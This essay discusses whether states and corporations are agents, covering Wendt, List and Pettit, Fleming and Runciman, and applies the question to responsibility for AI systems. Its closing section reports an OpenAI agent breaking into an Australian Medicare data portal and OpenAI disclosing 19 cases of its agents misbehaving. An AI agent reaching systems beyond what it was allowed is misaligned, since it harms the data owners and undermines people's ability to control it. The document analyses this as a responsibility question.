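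### Counting prices by machine

Some public bodies now use AI to monitor an economy. One is the European Central Bank (ECB), which sets interest rates for the 21 countries that use the euro. In 2023 Myriam Moufakkir, a senior ECB official, described how the bank collects product prices from websites and uses machine learning to sort them, because they are too numerous and untidy for older methods.

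This removes two of Cybersyn's limits. Chilean engineers had to choose about ten figures for each factory, because people typed them in and one computer processed them all. The ECB can follow a very large number of prices almost as they change. The ECB also no longer depends on reports from the people it is watching. A Chilean manager could send his figures late or make them up, but a shop has to show customers its real price.

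AI shortens the time the ECB takes to learn what shops are charging, but not the time its decisions take to affect prices. Economists generally think a change in interest rates takes a year or more to have its full effect. The bank's governing council, not the software, chooses the inflation target. It set the target at 2% in 2021, under a treaty that makes stable prices the bank's main task.

Collecting prices this way also loses the two-way communication that the telex network allowed. A Chilean factory that received a warning could reply that its boiler had broken and ask for a part, while a shop may not even know that the ECB is collecting its prices.

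## Whether states are agents: the debate in international relations since 1999

Deutsch's theory did not explain where a government's goals come from. Journalists and diplomats usually attribute them to the country, as when they say that Russia wants Ukraine to stay out of NATO. They might mean only that President Putin or most Russians want this. But Russian governments objected to NATO's expansion before Putin took office, and many people expect them to keep objecting after he leaves, so it is natural to conclude that the goal belongs to Russia itself.

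Scholars of international relations constantly talk about states as persons. Wight (2009), in *Agency*, suggests that their discipline depends on it, because if states are not agents, international theory is just political theory applied to a larger area. When pressed, though, most would say that states only behave "as if" they were persons. The political scientist Alexander Wendt disagreed. In *Social Theory of International Politics* (1999) he wrote that states are people too, and he defended the claim at length in *The state as person in international theory* (2004). He asked whether states have the inner qualities that make a human being a person, not whether they are persons in law, and he considered purposes, life and consciousness in turn.

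### What a state intends

Wendt thought that theories that treat states as persons explain world politics so well that it would be a miracle if states were not persons. Scientists accepted atoms on similar grounds long before anyone could see one. The argument depends on how well these theories predict what states do. In early 2022 many analysts reasoned that invading Ukraine would do Russia far more harm than good, and wrongly concluded that it would not invade. The decision depended on what Putin believed about Ukraine's army and government, so it would have been more useful to know his beliefs than to reason about Russia as if it were a person.

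Wendt had better arguments against reductionism, the view that a state's intentions are nothing more than those of its members. Anyone listing the individuals whose intentions made up the American invasion of Iraq in 2003 has to identify them as citizens, soldiers or officials of the United States, which already refers to the state. Some of them opposed the war and took part because it was their job. The invasion might also have gone ahead with other people in the same posts. And nobody can invade a country alone or control everything an army does, so it is odd to say that any one of them intended the whole invasion.

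Wendt held that a state's intentions depend on its members much as a mind depends on a brain. If the members of two states had exactly the same intentions, the states would too, but many different sets of members could give a state the same intentions. He also cited a study of navigation on an American navy ship, where several sailors share the work of finding the ship's position and none of them does it all. He thought states know how to fight wars in the same way. If a mind is just something that computes, as many cognitive scientists believe, then states have minds.

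The ship illustrates shared calculation well but is a poor example of shared purpose, because the captain or the admiralty chooses the port. The sailors could work out their position equally well on the way to any other. To show that a state has goals of its own, Wendt needed a case where the group's decision differs from what its members want.

### Beehives and feelings

Biologists have no agreed definition of life, so Wendt compared states with organisms on five features. Like an organism, a state is a distinct individual with its own history. Its parts are interdependent, since citizens and the state cannot exist without each other. It also maintains a boundary, resists decay and picks out the information that matters to its survival. But it does not reproduce through genes, and whereas a rat's leg dies when cut off, a state's parts can outlive it. Some sixteen million East Germans survived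 the end of East Germany in 1990.

Wendt therefore called states superorganisms, like beehives. He took war as evidence that natural selection works on whole states, since young people who die for their country give up the chance to have children. This evidence is weak, because worker bees defend a hive full of close relatives without being forced to, while states conscript soldiers and punish deserters. Defeated populations also usually survive and have children under the victor's rule. Wars may still favour some institutions over others, because states copy the armies and tax offices of the winners, but companies copy each other too.

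People also say that states feel anger, fear and humiliation. Wendt was more cautious about this claim. He thought that if everything is ultimately physical, a state cannot be conscious, because it has no body. When a crowd burns a foreign flag, individuals feel the anger on their state's behalf. He saw no way to defend the idea that states are conscious without giving up that view, which he later tried to do with a theory based on quantum physics.

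Adam Lerner has since argued that states could be conscious. Duck of Minerva's *Awkward States* (2022) judged that he had argued this fairly well, but that scholars would carry on as before whether or not they agreed. That may be true of scholars, but whether the state is conscious would matter much more to a soldier ordered to die for its survival, because a state without feelings does not lose anything if it ceases to exist.

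### The replies of 2004

The *Review of International Studies* published Wendt's article alongside pieces by three critics. One of them, Colin Wight, agreed that states are real but denied that they are persons. As Franke and Roos (2010) explain in *Actor, structure, process*, he regarded the state as a set of institutions that gives powers to the people inside it. A general can send a division across a border only because he holds a post in an army, but he is the one who sends it. Wendt answered that Wight had not gone far enough, because he denied that the state reduces to its members but allowed that its intentions do. Those two claims are consistent, however, since something can be more than its parts without having intentions, as a cathedral is more than a heap of stones.

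Neumann (2004), in *Beware of organicism*, discussed Wendt's claim that a state has a sense of self, consisting of a story its people tell about it. Neumann thought that comparing states with organisms led scholars to study finished things instead of relations. Wendt replied that the comparison did the opposite, because an organism must keep remaking its boundary. The story is a less secure basis for a self than either of them allowed, since a people may tell several, as Russians do about Russia, where the government imprisons people for telling some of them.

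Patrick Jackson reversed Wendt's slogan and argued that people are states too. In his view, society makes a human being a person by treating her as one, much as governments make a state by recognising it. Wendt objected that medieval courts put animals on trial. In 1386, a court at Falaise in Normandy had a sow hanged for killing a child, but treating the sow as a person did not make her understand the charge. Lerner reports in Duck of Minerva's *Conscious States in a World of Make Believe* that Jackson has since argued that scholars should be guided by a moral idea of personhood rather than by observed criteria. This avoids Wendt's objection, but it replaces the question of what states are with the question of how people ought to treat them.

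In *Anthropomorphism, personification and ethics* (2005), Peter Lomas doubted that any state is ever the perfect corporate agent Wendt described, and thought such a state would be suspect. Wendt shared some of this unease, writing that if states are real persons, liberals can no longer defend individual rights by saying that only individuals exist. He still thought it better for states to be persons than something vaguer, because persons are easier to hold to account.

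### Three ministers and a war

In *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit supplied the kind of case Wendt needed. Suppose three ministers have to decide whether to send troops into a neighbouring country. They agree that the state should intervene if, and only if, the threat is real and force would work.

| | Is the threat real? | Would force work? | Should we intervene? |
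|---|---|---|---|
| Defence minister | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Foreign minister | Yes | No | No |
| Finance minister | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority's answers are inconsistent even though each minister's own answers are consistent. A government that adopted all three majority views would have to tell parliament that the threat is real, that force would work, that these are the only two conditions for intervening, and that it will not intervene. To be consistent, it has to give up one of the majority's answers. It can intervene although two of the three ministers are against it, or stay out and deny either that the threat is real or that force would work, each of which two ministers believe.

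The gap is wider if there is a third condition, that international law allows the intervention, and each minister rejects a different one of the three. All three ministers then oppose the war, but a government that decides by voting on each condition will go to war, because each condition has a majority of two to one in favour.

An observer also can't work out the state's view of intervention by asking each minister about intervention. Suppose the foreign and finance ministers both think the threat is imaginary. They vote against intervening, as they did before, but this time the majority also denies that the threat is real, so the government stays out. List (2021) makes the general point in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* that a group's attitudes can depend entirely on its members' attitudes and still not match them question by question.

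An individualist will answer that three people and a voting rule explain everything that happened. The ministers adopted the rule, and they can change it if they don't like the result. Franke and Roos hold that only human beings act, since only they have bodies, reflect on themselves and think of new explanations. Like Wight, they suspect that what looks like a group's intention is often an unintended consequence of what individuals did. The jurist Hans Kelsen, quoted in *International criminal bodies*, wrote more bluntly that it is "never the state but always a certain individual who is acting". The debate continues in Spiegel's *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals* (2026), which sets List and Pettit's theory against the psychologist Michael Tomasello's research on how individuals align their intentions.

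An individualist who denies that groups are agents can cite examining boards. If a candidate has to pass two papers, most examiners may pass him on each although most would fail him overall, yet nobody thinks this gives the board a mind. But the board can forget the candidate the next day, whereas a government has to deal with the consequences of its decisions. If it has told its allies that a threat is real, they will remember this when it asks them for help. If it then decides to intervene, a foreign minister who voted against the intervention must still plan it, reasoning from premises he may not accept. In List and Pettit's account, groups become agents by noticing when a new decision conflicts with an old one and settling which to keep.

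This shows that a state's policy can have a logic of its own, and that a historian who knew only what each minister wanted would fail to explain the war. But the ministers and their staff may still be doing all the reasoning.

The argument also applies better to some states than to others. On 21 February 2022 Putin asked his security council, on television, whether Russia should recognise two breakaway regions of Ukraine, and he corrected his head of foreign intelligence, who had stumbled over the answer. When one man settles every question, the state is as consistent as he is and its judgement cannot differ from his, so on matters like recognition "what Russia wants" mostly means what Putin wants.

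### Who pays for a dictator's war?

Saddam Hussein's army invaded Kuwait in August 1990. The United Nations Security Council held Iraq liable for the damage. Iraq paid $52.4 billion in compensation, mostly from oil revenue, and made the last payment in January 2022, almost nineteen years after an American-led invasion removed Saddam. In *Introduction to Leviathan on a Leash*, Fleming asks why Iraqis should have had to pay for a war waged by a dictator who terrorised them. In the book itself, he compares his own theory of state responsibility with two established ones.

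One position treats states as moral agents. For Toni Erskine, a political theorist, an institution qualifies if it can deliberate and decide, has an identity that lasts over time and does not depend on particular members, and sees itself as a unit. She excludes nations, and a nation without a government cannot decide anything. On this theory, Iraq owed reparations for invading Kuwait because it did wrong when it could have done otherwise. The theory fits a country with a cabinet, committees and records better than it fits Iraq under Saddam Hussein, who decided on the invasion with a handful of advisers. In 2003 the occupying powers also dissolved the army and banned the ruling party. If Iraq was an agent because of how it made decisions, it is doubtful that the same agent still existed to pay the reparations.

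International lawyers treat the state as a principal, someone who answers for what others do on his behalf, as an employer does. Under the articles on state responsibility that the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2001, a state is responsible even for officials who disobey orders, provided they act in their official capacity. On this view, it doesn't matter how Saddam reached his decision or who governed Iraq afterwards. The payment is not a punishment either, since the International Court of Justice held in 2007, in a case about genocide in Bosnia, that a state's responsibility is not criminal. This is the clearest answer, and the Security Council acted on it. But an employer can normally choose and dismiss his employees, and ordinary Iraqis had no such power over Saddam.

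Fleming reads Hobbes's state as a character that an actor plays, and from this he tries to explain how a state's responsibilities come to fall on its citizens. Subjects authorise a representative, who acts in the state's name, and the state passes the benefits and burdens on to its subjects. Fleming calls state responsibility tragic, and argues only that it can be politically legitimate under certain conditions, not that it is fair to subjects.

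Iraq is a hard case for Fleming because he rejects Hobbes's idea that authority is unlimited and irrevocable. Hobbes thought that people who submit out of fear have still authorised their ruler. If Fleming agrees, Iraqis authorised Saddam even though he terrorised them. If he does not, the Kuwaitis may have had a claim against Saddam but none against Iraq. In *Lechner on Leviathan on a Leash*, Lechner asks whether Fleming can pass a state's responsibilities on to its subjects without giving authorisation a larger place in his theory.

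The lawyers' rule is the best guide to who owes the money, because the victims of an invasion should not have to investigate how a dictatorship takes decisions. Fleming's theory is more useful for deciding how heavy the burden should be. The less people did to authorise their ruler, the stronger the case for lenient terms. In May 2003, within weeks of Saddam's fall, the Security Council cut Iraq's payments from 25% of its oil revenue to 5%.

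### From group agents to AI

List applied his account of groups to AI in 2021. In his view, a robot and a company can both be agents, one made of electronics and the other of people. He therefore suggests that companies and states are AI systems that run on social hardware.

He was mainly concerned about responsibility gaps. In March 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. The man who should have closed the doors was asleep, the officer who should have checked them had gone to another post, and managers had dismissed requests for a warning light. An inquiry found that "the disease of sloppiness" had infected the company from top to bottom. But a prosecution of the company for manslaughter collapsed in 1990, because the law required prosecutors to find one senior person who was personally guilty.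 Pettit argues that the company should have answered for its own procedures. List expects similar cases with AI, in which a system does serious harm even though everyone who made, owned or operated it took reasonable care.

List would hold a company or an AI system responsible only if it can make moral judgements and respond to them, has the information it needs, and controls its own choices. He wants regulators to keep autonomous systems out of high-stakes work unless they meet these conditions or someone has accepted liability for them in advance. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a comment on his article, objects that requiring moral AI is too onerous when there are other ways to check a system's quality. It adds that transferring liability to a group fills the gap in responsibility only if there is an independent reason to hold that group responsible.

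List compares the legal rights of AI systems with those of universities. A university does not matter for its own sake, but the law lets it own buildings and sign contracts because its work requires this. He would give AI systems legal rights on the same terms, if this served humans and perhaps animals. He thinks an entity would need at least the potential for consciousness to have rights for its own sake. In *What is it like to be a group agent?* (2016), he had already used a theory that links consciousness to highly integrated information, and he thinks companies and states lack the necessary integration. In 2021 he thought the same of existing AI systems, but he did not rule out consciousness in later ones.

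The comparison between groups and AI is weakest when somebody asks for reasons. The ferry inquiry could question the man who had slept, the officer who had left and the managers who had refused the light, and compare their answers. A company may be able to respond to moral argument only because the people in it can. List concedes that an AI system has no members to give it this ability, but replies that the test is whether the whole system responds to reasons, however it is built. Current chatbots partly meet that standard, since they will defend a recommendation, consider an objection and revise the answer. But a chatbot's explanation is another output of the system under investigation, and an investigator cannot question its parts separately. In a department, any member of staff can contradict the official account, as Colleen Taylor did over Robodebt.

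Many organisations will contain both people and AI systems. At a University of Oxford workshop, *Artificial Intelligence and Collective Agency* (2025), the philosopher David Storrs-Fox spoke on whether such a group can be blameworthy. Suppose that in the vote on intervention, the defence and foreign ministers had each believed in the threat only because an AI system reported it. An inquiry could ask the ministers why they trusted the system, and might blame them for doing so, but it could not learn from them why the state had believed the threat was real.

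## Runciman's thesis: states and corporations as an earlier handover to machines

List compared states and companies with AI systems to work out who should be held responsible when one of them does harm. In *The Handover*, David Runciman (2023), the Cambridge political theorist who reads Hobbes's state as a person by fiction, uses the same comparison to retell modern history. He argues that in the seventeenth century, long before computers, people began giving control of their lives to powerful artificial agents, first states and later corporations. Wiener had already described governments and armies as machines made of people, but he did not use the idea to explain why the modern world is rich.

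Runciman presented the argument to AI researchers in December 2017, in a talk called *States, corporations, thinking machines* at a conference in Long Beach, California. The talk was part of a symposium on kinds of intelligence, where other speakers discussed children, plants and animals. He described the conference the next month in the London Review of Books. Demis Hassabis of DeepMind had shown the audience AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess and within four hours could beat the best existing chess program. Runciman thought that stories about AI paid too much attention to brilliant people and programs, and too little to the companies behind them. He called a corporation an "artificial thinking machine", because information goes in and decisions come out that no individual can claim as his own. People blamed Uber's misconduct on its founder, Travis Kalanick, but the business carried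 on after he left.

### Agents that need not think

In the same article Runciman admitted that nobody knows whether corporations think, and in the book he made his case without assuming that they do. He explains the point with an exercise from management training. A group has to cross an imaginary river, using sheets of paper as islands that are too far apart for anyone to cross alone. The group needs combined strength to help people across the gaps, and a shared decision about how to do it. Outside the training room, different people often supply the strength and the decisions. Architects planned the stadiums for the 2022 World Cup in Qatar together, for example, while migrant workers who had no say in the plans did the physical work of building them.

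Runciman calls the state an artificial agent, something people make that can act on a scale none of them could match. For instance, a state may still be paying a pension long after everyone in parliament who voted for it has died. Runciman thinks the state is remarkable for what it does rather than how well it thinks. It is not literally a robot, since nobody can touch it, or an AI, since Hobbes never credited it with an intelligence of its own and thought groups were usually stupider than their members.

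In a hostile review, *David Runciman's armchair politics*, Eagleton (2023) complains that Runciman never properly defines "artificial" and uses it as if it meant "collective". The complaint is partly fair. Runciman notes that automata were traditionally "made not born", but a committee that neighbours form to organise a street festival is also made, and nobody would call it a machine. He needs a feature that modern states and corporations share with machines and that other groups lack.

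### One blueprint

Runciman argues that people can copy modern states and corporations, which can work "regardless of the people and places they have to work with". Denmark and South Korea are both prosperous but have little else in common, so he infers that a shared blueprint helps explain their prosperity. He does not count Rome, which lasted longer than any state that exists today, or the Catholic Church, which has lasted for two thousand years, as this kind of machine. Before modern times, he argues, people found such institutions very hard to transplant. He accepts that no two states are identical and that copying is harder than it looks.

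Eagleton objects that feudalism spread widely too, and that Britain and Bolivia differ as states because of colonialism, war and revolution. The two institutions that Runciman excludes are better counterexamples. In the first century Rome gave several towns in southern Spain charters with nearly the same wording, so historians can use the surviving bronze tablets of one to fill gaps in another. The Cistercian monks, who lived by one rule and inspected each other's houses, opened more than 500 abbeys between Portugal and Poland within about a century of their order's founding in 1098.

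Runciman could reply that the towns still belonged to one empire and the abbeys to one order, whereas Denmark and South Korea govern themselves. The difference is real, but it means people could copy institutions long before the modern state, and that the important change was in what they copied.

The claim that the copies work anywhere is harder to defend. The economist Alberto Chong and colleagues posted ten letters to invented business addresses in each of 159 countries. All the countries had signed a postal convention that required them to send such letters back. About 60% came back. Some countries returned all ten and others returned none, though they too had post offices and the same rules.

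Constitutions have the same problem. Since 1789 the average written constitution has lasted less than twenty years, according to the political scientists Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton. Liberia adopted one on the American model in 1847, with a president, a two-house legislature and a supreme court, but a single party held power from 1878 until a coup in 1980. A constitution may require a president to obey the courts, but he will do so only if he expects officials, soldiers or voters to desert him otherwise. Copying the text does not create that expectation.

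Russia's company law of the 1990s is an instructive failure because its drafters foresaw the difficulty. Bernard Black and Reinier Kraakman, two American professors who helped draft it, knew that Russian courts were weak, so they relied less on lawsuits and more on giving shareholders a vote on large deals. Many managers ignored the rules or found ways round them, for example by selling their company's goods cheaply to firms they owned. By 2000 Black and Kraakman were writing, with their Russian colleague Anna Tarassova, about what had gone wrong.

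Some transplants do succeed. Japan postponed a civil code that a French adviser had largely drafted, and had Japanese lawyers rewrite it before it came into force in 1898. In a study of 49 countries, Daniel Berkowitz, Katharina Pistor and Jean-François Richard found that legal institutions worked better where local people had adapted the imported law or already knew it well. This mattered more than whether the law was originally English, French or German. Imported institutions therefore depend on people who understand them and want them to work.

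Runciman's own remarks about Donald Trump suggest the same thing. In *Lewis-Runciman transcript* (Lewis and Runciman, 2023), a conversation about the book a few months after it came out, Runciman tells the journalist Helen Lewis that the American state is an impersonal machine in which presidents come and go, and that Trump is dangerous because he is making it personal. But no president could make the state personal if the machine worked whoever was in charge.

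### The First Singularity

Futurists use "the Singularity" for a time when machines change human life so deeply that the old limits no longer apply. Runciman thinks this has already happened once, in what he calls the First Singularity. After thousands of years near zero, economic growth rose sharply over the past two centuries, while life expectancy more than doubled. AI may bring a second Singularity, but states and corporations made AI possible, and he expects their rivalry to decide how people use it.

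Runciman says only that states and corporations "facilitated" the First Singularity, and he lists other explanations, including science, capitalism and luck. But he also makes the much larger claim that states and corporations built the modern world.

The dates are a difficulty for Runciman's thesis. He traces the modern state to the seventeenth century, but Stephen Broadberry and other economic historians estimate that output per head in Britain rose by only about a third during the eighteenth century. At that rate incomes take about 240 years to double, compared with a little over thirty in the second half of the twentieth century. Life expectancy at birth in England was in the high thirties in 1700 and still only about forty in 1850.

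The modern corporation arrived late too. An Act of 1720 made it hard to form a company with tradable shares, and Parliament repealed it only in 1825. Most companies could not offer their shareholders limited liability until 1855. James Watt sold his steam engines through a partnership, and partnerships or families owned most of the early cotton mills. The railways fit Runciman's account better. A railway company needed thousands of investors and an Act of Parliament that let it force landowners to sell.

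The historian E. A. Wrigley attributed England's economic growth mainly to coal. A forest grows only so much wood in a year, so a country that burns wood soon reaches a limit. Coal supplied about a tenth of the energy used in England and Wales in the 1560s and more than nine-tenths in the 1850s. To get as much heat from firewood in the 1850s, the English would have needed woods about one and a half times the size of their country. Technology also mattered, since steam engines pumped water out of the deeper mines. But China had coal too, and Wrigley's argument is better at explaining how growth could continue than why it began where it did.

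Other economists credit institutions, and Korea is their best example. Open Letters Review's *The Handover by David Runciman* calls the passage about Denmark and South Korea "startlingly stupid". That is too harsh, but explaining what made two countries rich requires comparing them with similar countries that stayed poor. Since the 1940s, two states have divided a people who shared a language, history and technology. According to South Korea's central bank, the average income in the North is now about a thirtieth of the South's. Yet North Korea is also a modern state, with ministries, passports, state companies and a very large army.

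Runciman can explain this with his view, reported by Eagleton, that growth came where a strong state and an independent society balanced each other, and that too much state power destroyed the incentive to do business. Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson make a similar argument in *The Narrow Corridor*. Their book was on the reading list for *States, Corporations, Robots*, a University of Cambridge course on Runciman's subject that began in January 2021. The explanation is plausible, but it implies that growth depended as much on limits to the state's power as on the state itself.

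His case is stronger on health. In 1854 the doctor John Snow traced an outbreak of cholera in London to a water pump, but rebuilding the city's drains took a public board with the power to borrow millions of pounds and tax Londoners to repay the debt. States did not make most of the discoveries behind longer lives, but without states many of those discoveries would have reached far fewer people.

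### Who handed over what?

The idea of a handover assumes that someone had something to give. Runciman writes that "we" built states and corporations for our own convenience. Eagleton asks whether "we" includes the Indians who died under British rule or the Native Americans whom settlers massacred, and calls the process "a smash-and-grab". Runciman does list colonial exploitation, world wars and environmental damage among the horrors that states and corporations can unleash "when they go wrong". Eagleton thinks nothing had gone wrong, because the state was serving the class that controlled it. The example of the East India Company supports his view, since the company was doing what its shareholders wanted when it collected taxes in Bengal.

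The word "handover" also fits Runciman's two model countries badly. Japan annexed Korea in 1910 and built much of a modern administration there without asking Koreans. In Denmark, most peasant men could not legally leave the estate where they were born until the crown began to free them in 1788. These peasants had little power to hand over, and the state took some power from their landlords.

Many people later gained power over the state itself. The share of British adults who could vote rose from about 5% in 1831 to about 97% after 1928. Citizens can also take their government to court, as the victims of Robodebt did. A vote gives one person very little influence over a large state, though this is more than most of their ancestors had over a king.

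"Handover" describes practical dependence better than it describes political power. A Danish peasant in 1750 could not move to the next parish without permission, but he could grow his own food, mend his roof and cut peat to heat his house. His descendants can live where they like and vote out the government, but they rely on power companies, supermarkets and ministries for almost all their practical needs, and few could manage for a month if these stopped working. Runciman's comparison with AI works for dependence, because people can come to depend on a machine without anyone deciding that they should.

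### The human parts

Open Letters Review sees a central flaw in the comparison because states and corporations consist of people and cannot exist apart from them, while AI increasingly can. *Paschal Donohoe reviews David Runciman's The Handover*, written when Donohoe was president of the Eurogroup, the group of finance ministers from the euro countries, similarly objects that states and corporations do not exist independently of voters or shareholders. A state does need voters, but it does not depend on any particular ones, as the Greek debt shows.

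Runciman had conceded most of this in his introduction, writing that states and corporations "are not purely mechanical" and have never entirely escaped their human make-up. He fears that AI may let them escape it, and that states, corporations and AI systems might then co-operate and leave people out. Engelsberg Ideas' *Leviathan 2.0* (2023), a favourable review, highlights his comparison of people to horses, which lost most of their usefulness within a few decades of the motor car's arrival.

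OpenAI's dismissal and rehiring of its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 showed how much companies still depended on people. Runciman, who spoke to Lewis just after the dismissal, took it as proof that a company's structure matters as much as how clever its people are, since Altman could be "the smartest guy in the world" and still lose his job to a majority of a six-member board. But Altman was back within five days, after more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave and Microsoft offered to hire them. Like the officials Arendt hoped for, the staff won by threatening to withdraw their support. That threat would have counted for less in a company that used AI for most of their work.

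Runciman also told Lewis why states might want fewer people in their machinery. Nuclear deterrence resembles the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who throws his steering wheel out of the window will probably win, because the other driver can see that he is no longer able to swerve. A state can send a similar signal by letting a machine decide whether to retaliate, since a machine has no qualms. Runciman thinks this is one reason China spends heavily on military AI. If both sides let machines decide, however, neither can back down.

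One case suggests that people may leave the process gradually. *The silent coup* (Dunn 2026) reports that a British act of parliament already contains words composed by a large language model. Officials knew this and decided not to make it public. Members of Parliament still voted on the act, presumably without knowing, so the decision was legally theirs. Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (May 2026), think that grand predictions about AI dissolving human institutions are more likely to confuse clever people than to guide policy. The British case partly supports them, because Parliament is still there and human officials chose to use the model. But the officials' silence made it harder for outsiders to object.

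### Picking a side

Runciman thinks people have lived among artificial agents for too long, and are too weak without them, to simply side with humanity against machines. They have to decide which agents offer "the best chance of still being us". Smith, in *Cyborgs Old & New*, takes this to mean that people should repair states and corporations so that these institutions can restrain AI. Publishers Weekly's review, *The Handover* (2023), values the book more for its diagnosis of how individuals have disappeared into large impersonal systems over several centuries.

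In the conversation with Lewis, Runciman argued that people should redesign institutions instead of trying to change human nature. For example, he gave a rough estimate that 100 corporations are responsible, mostly indirectly, for 70% of carbon emissions, and said it would be easier to rewire those companies than to change everyone's habits. The best-known version of that figure counts coal, oil and gas producers, many of them state-owned, and includes emissions from customers burning the fuel. Rewiring the producers would therefore also change how people heat their homes and travel, and voters might object.

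He also seemed to trust the state more than companies, at least for protection. He pointed out that even the largest companies have no army or currency, and that American officials had stopped Facebook's plan for its own currency. In a crisis, both banks and ordinary people turn to the state.

But supporting the state does not settle how much of its work AI should do. According to Eagleton, Runciman expects that giving AI more political power would produce better answers to policy questions but less accountability, and that giving the public more power would do the reverse. Few states train leading models themselves, so even if people sided with the state against the companies, a company's model might still make many of the state's decisions.

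## Machines as representatives, legal persons and authors

Hobbes's theory has three possible roles for an AI system that takes decisions for a government. It could be a representative and act in the state's name, as George Papaconstantinou did when he signed for Greece. It could be a person by fiction, like the bridge whose overseer buys planks for it. Or it could be an author, one of those who authorise the state's acts and have to answer for them. Hobbes counted even a bridge as a person by fiction, so he could hardly have excluded a computer, but he expected representatives and authors to be human.

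### Robotic representatives

Fleming considers machines as representatives at the end of *Leviathan on a Leash*, in a section called "Cyborg States and Robotic Representatives". Hobbes assumed that the parts of a state would be human, but Fleming expects this to change as states rely on algorithms to make decisions and on machines to carry them out.

Theories of responsibility usually treat a machine as a tool. A soldier who shoots a civilian is as responsible as if he had used his bare hands, because the rifle decides nothing. Fleming thinks this view fails once machines can learn. In his example, a soldier sends a driverless vehicle to deliver supplies and chooses only the destination. The vehicle swerves onto a pavement and runs over a pedestrian. The soldier could not have foreseen this, and perhaps the manufacturer couldn't either, because the vehicle had kept learning from data it collected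 on the road.

The result is a responsibility gap of the kind List expects AI to produce. Fleming adds that the state has an "attribution gap". On the usual view, a state acts only when some individual's act counts as the state's. So if no individual ran the pedestrian over, it seems the state didn't either.

Organisations can produce similar gaps without robots, as in the *Herald of Free Enterprise* disaster. Fleming describes an autonomous robot as "collective action congealed in an object", because many people built it and nobody can trace its behaviour back to any of them.

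Fleming therefore proposes to treat such a robot as an unusual kind of representative, one that can act for others but cannot be held responsible for its own actions. A court would no longer have to connect the swerve to the soldier, but only to decide whether the state had authorised the vehicle to act in its name. As a result, he expects states to become responsible for more, and individual criminals to become harder to find. Suppose a fleet of drones attacks a convoy of refugees, although the people who deployed it had tested it thoroughly and found it less dangerous to civilians than aircraft with human operators. The state can owe compensation, much as an employer does for an accident his driver caused. But guilt requires intent, which cannot pass from one person to another.

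Fleming doubts that compensation would satisfy the public. He suggests reviving the deodand, an old English rule under which the owner of an object that had killed someone forfeited it to the Crown. The state would hand the drones to an international organisation, which would sell or scrap them.

Sætra (2021), in *Confounding Complexity of Machine Action*, also starts from Hobbes but considers the responsibility gap an illusion. He imagines a man who points a gun at the street and connects it to a program that picks 0 or 1 at random every minute and fires on 1. When the gun kills a passer-by, the man tells the police that he had no idea when it would shoot, an excuse nobody would accept. Sætra adds that if unpredictability did excuse the makers of machines, they would have a reason to make them unpredictable.

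The example is less like the drones than it looks. The man did not know when the gun would fire, but he knew that it would fire soon. The chance of it staying silent for ten minutes is

(1/2)¹⁰ = 1/1,024.

The people who deployed the drones had good evidence that doing so reduced the danger to civilians. Sætra is right that whoever deploys a machine should be liable for what it does, predictable or not. But this liability does not make anyone a criminal, so it does not refute Fleming's second prediction. Sætra would not mind much, because he agrees with Hobbes that punishment should correct behaviour, not satisfy a desire for revenge.

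Hobbes's own rules cause Fleming more trouble. Under them, a representative who exceeds his commission is solely responsible for what he does, but a driverless vehicle has no money to pay for the damage it causes. Fleming avoids this problem by treating the decision to deploy a robot as authority for whatever damage it then does. This rule is sensible but closer to the law on employers than to Hobbes, who gave such unlimited authority only to the sovereign.

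### Who is to blame?

Toni Erskine thinks that some institutions are moral agents but that AI systems are not. Erskine (2024), in *AI and the future of IR*, calls AI systems tools of the people and states that use them. She holds that a moral agent can reflect on its reasons for doing something and act on that reflection, and she found that AI systems lacked this "reflexive autonomy". She also said that theorists would have to reassess her verdict as the technology developed. Today's chatbots respond to objections, but whether they reflect on reasons of their own is open to dispute.

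Erskine worries more about how machines affect their users, who may stop seeing themselves as responsible, than about what machines might become. Filler (2026), in *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, fears the same of military commanders, who could use AI as a pretext for giving up their own judgement.

Fleming and Erskine disagree about whether a machine is a tool, but they agree that nobody should blame it. Their more important difference concerns the state. Erskine could blame a state for how it decided to use the drones, whereas Fleming, who denies that states have intentions, could only ask it to pay. Erskine might also object that calling a drone a "representative" encourages the habit she fears, blaming machines, because "the drone did it" is a more tempting excuse if the drone has an official position.

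Albania has given an AI system such a position. In September 2025 the prime minister, Edi Rama, presented Diella, a program with the face of a woman in traditional dress, as the minister for public procurement. He promised that it would rid government tenders of corruption. According to Pérez (2026), in *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción*, Diella began as a chatbot that Albania's state information agency built with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI.

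Diella's title does not make it a representative in Hobbes's sense. The decree that appointed the government made Rama responsible for creating and running Diella. If Diella chose a firm to build a road, the contract would bind Albania because human officials had the authority to make it, with or without Diella's advice.

Using a program as a minister does not prevent the people who build it from taking bribes. ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026) reported that, a year after the appointment, the agency that developed Diella was under investigation over an alleged scheme to rig tenders. Sula (2026), in *Albanie : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher la corruption*, had already accused those behind Diella of using it to hide embezzlement. Rama has kept Diella. On 25 September 2026 he told the United Nations General Assembly that Albania had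 created it to make public services more accessible and the state more accountable, according to Zëri's *Rama* (2026).

If someone altered Diella's software to favour one bidder, Albania could argue that the resulting contract was never its own act, since Fleming holds that a corrupt official misrepresents the state. The losing bidders would still want to know who had altered the software. If they blamed Diella, they would make the mistake Erskine warns against, and the culprit could escape blame.

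### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an AI agent belonging to OpenAI broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not hear of it until September. The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026).

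Suppose that nobody told the agent to break in and that it was only a tool. OpenAI is then to blame if it should have foreseen the danger. Whether it should have done so in June may be debatable, but this will be much less debatable next time, because by 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, as Fortune reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026).

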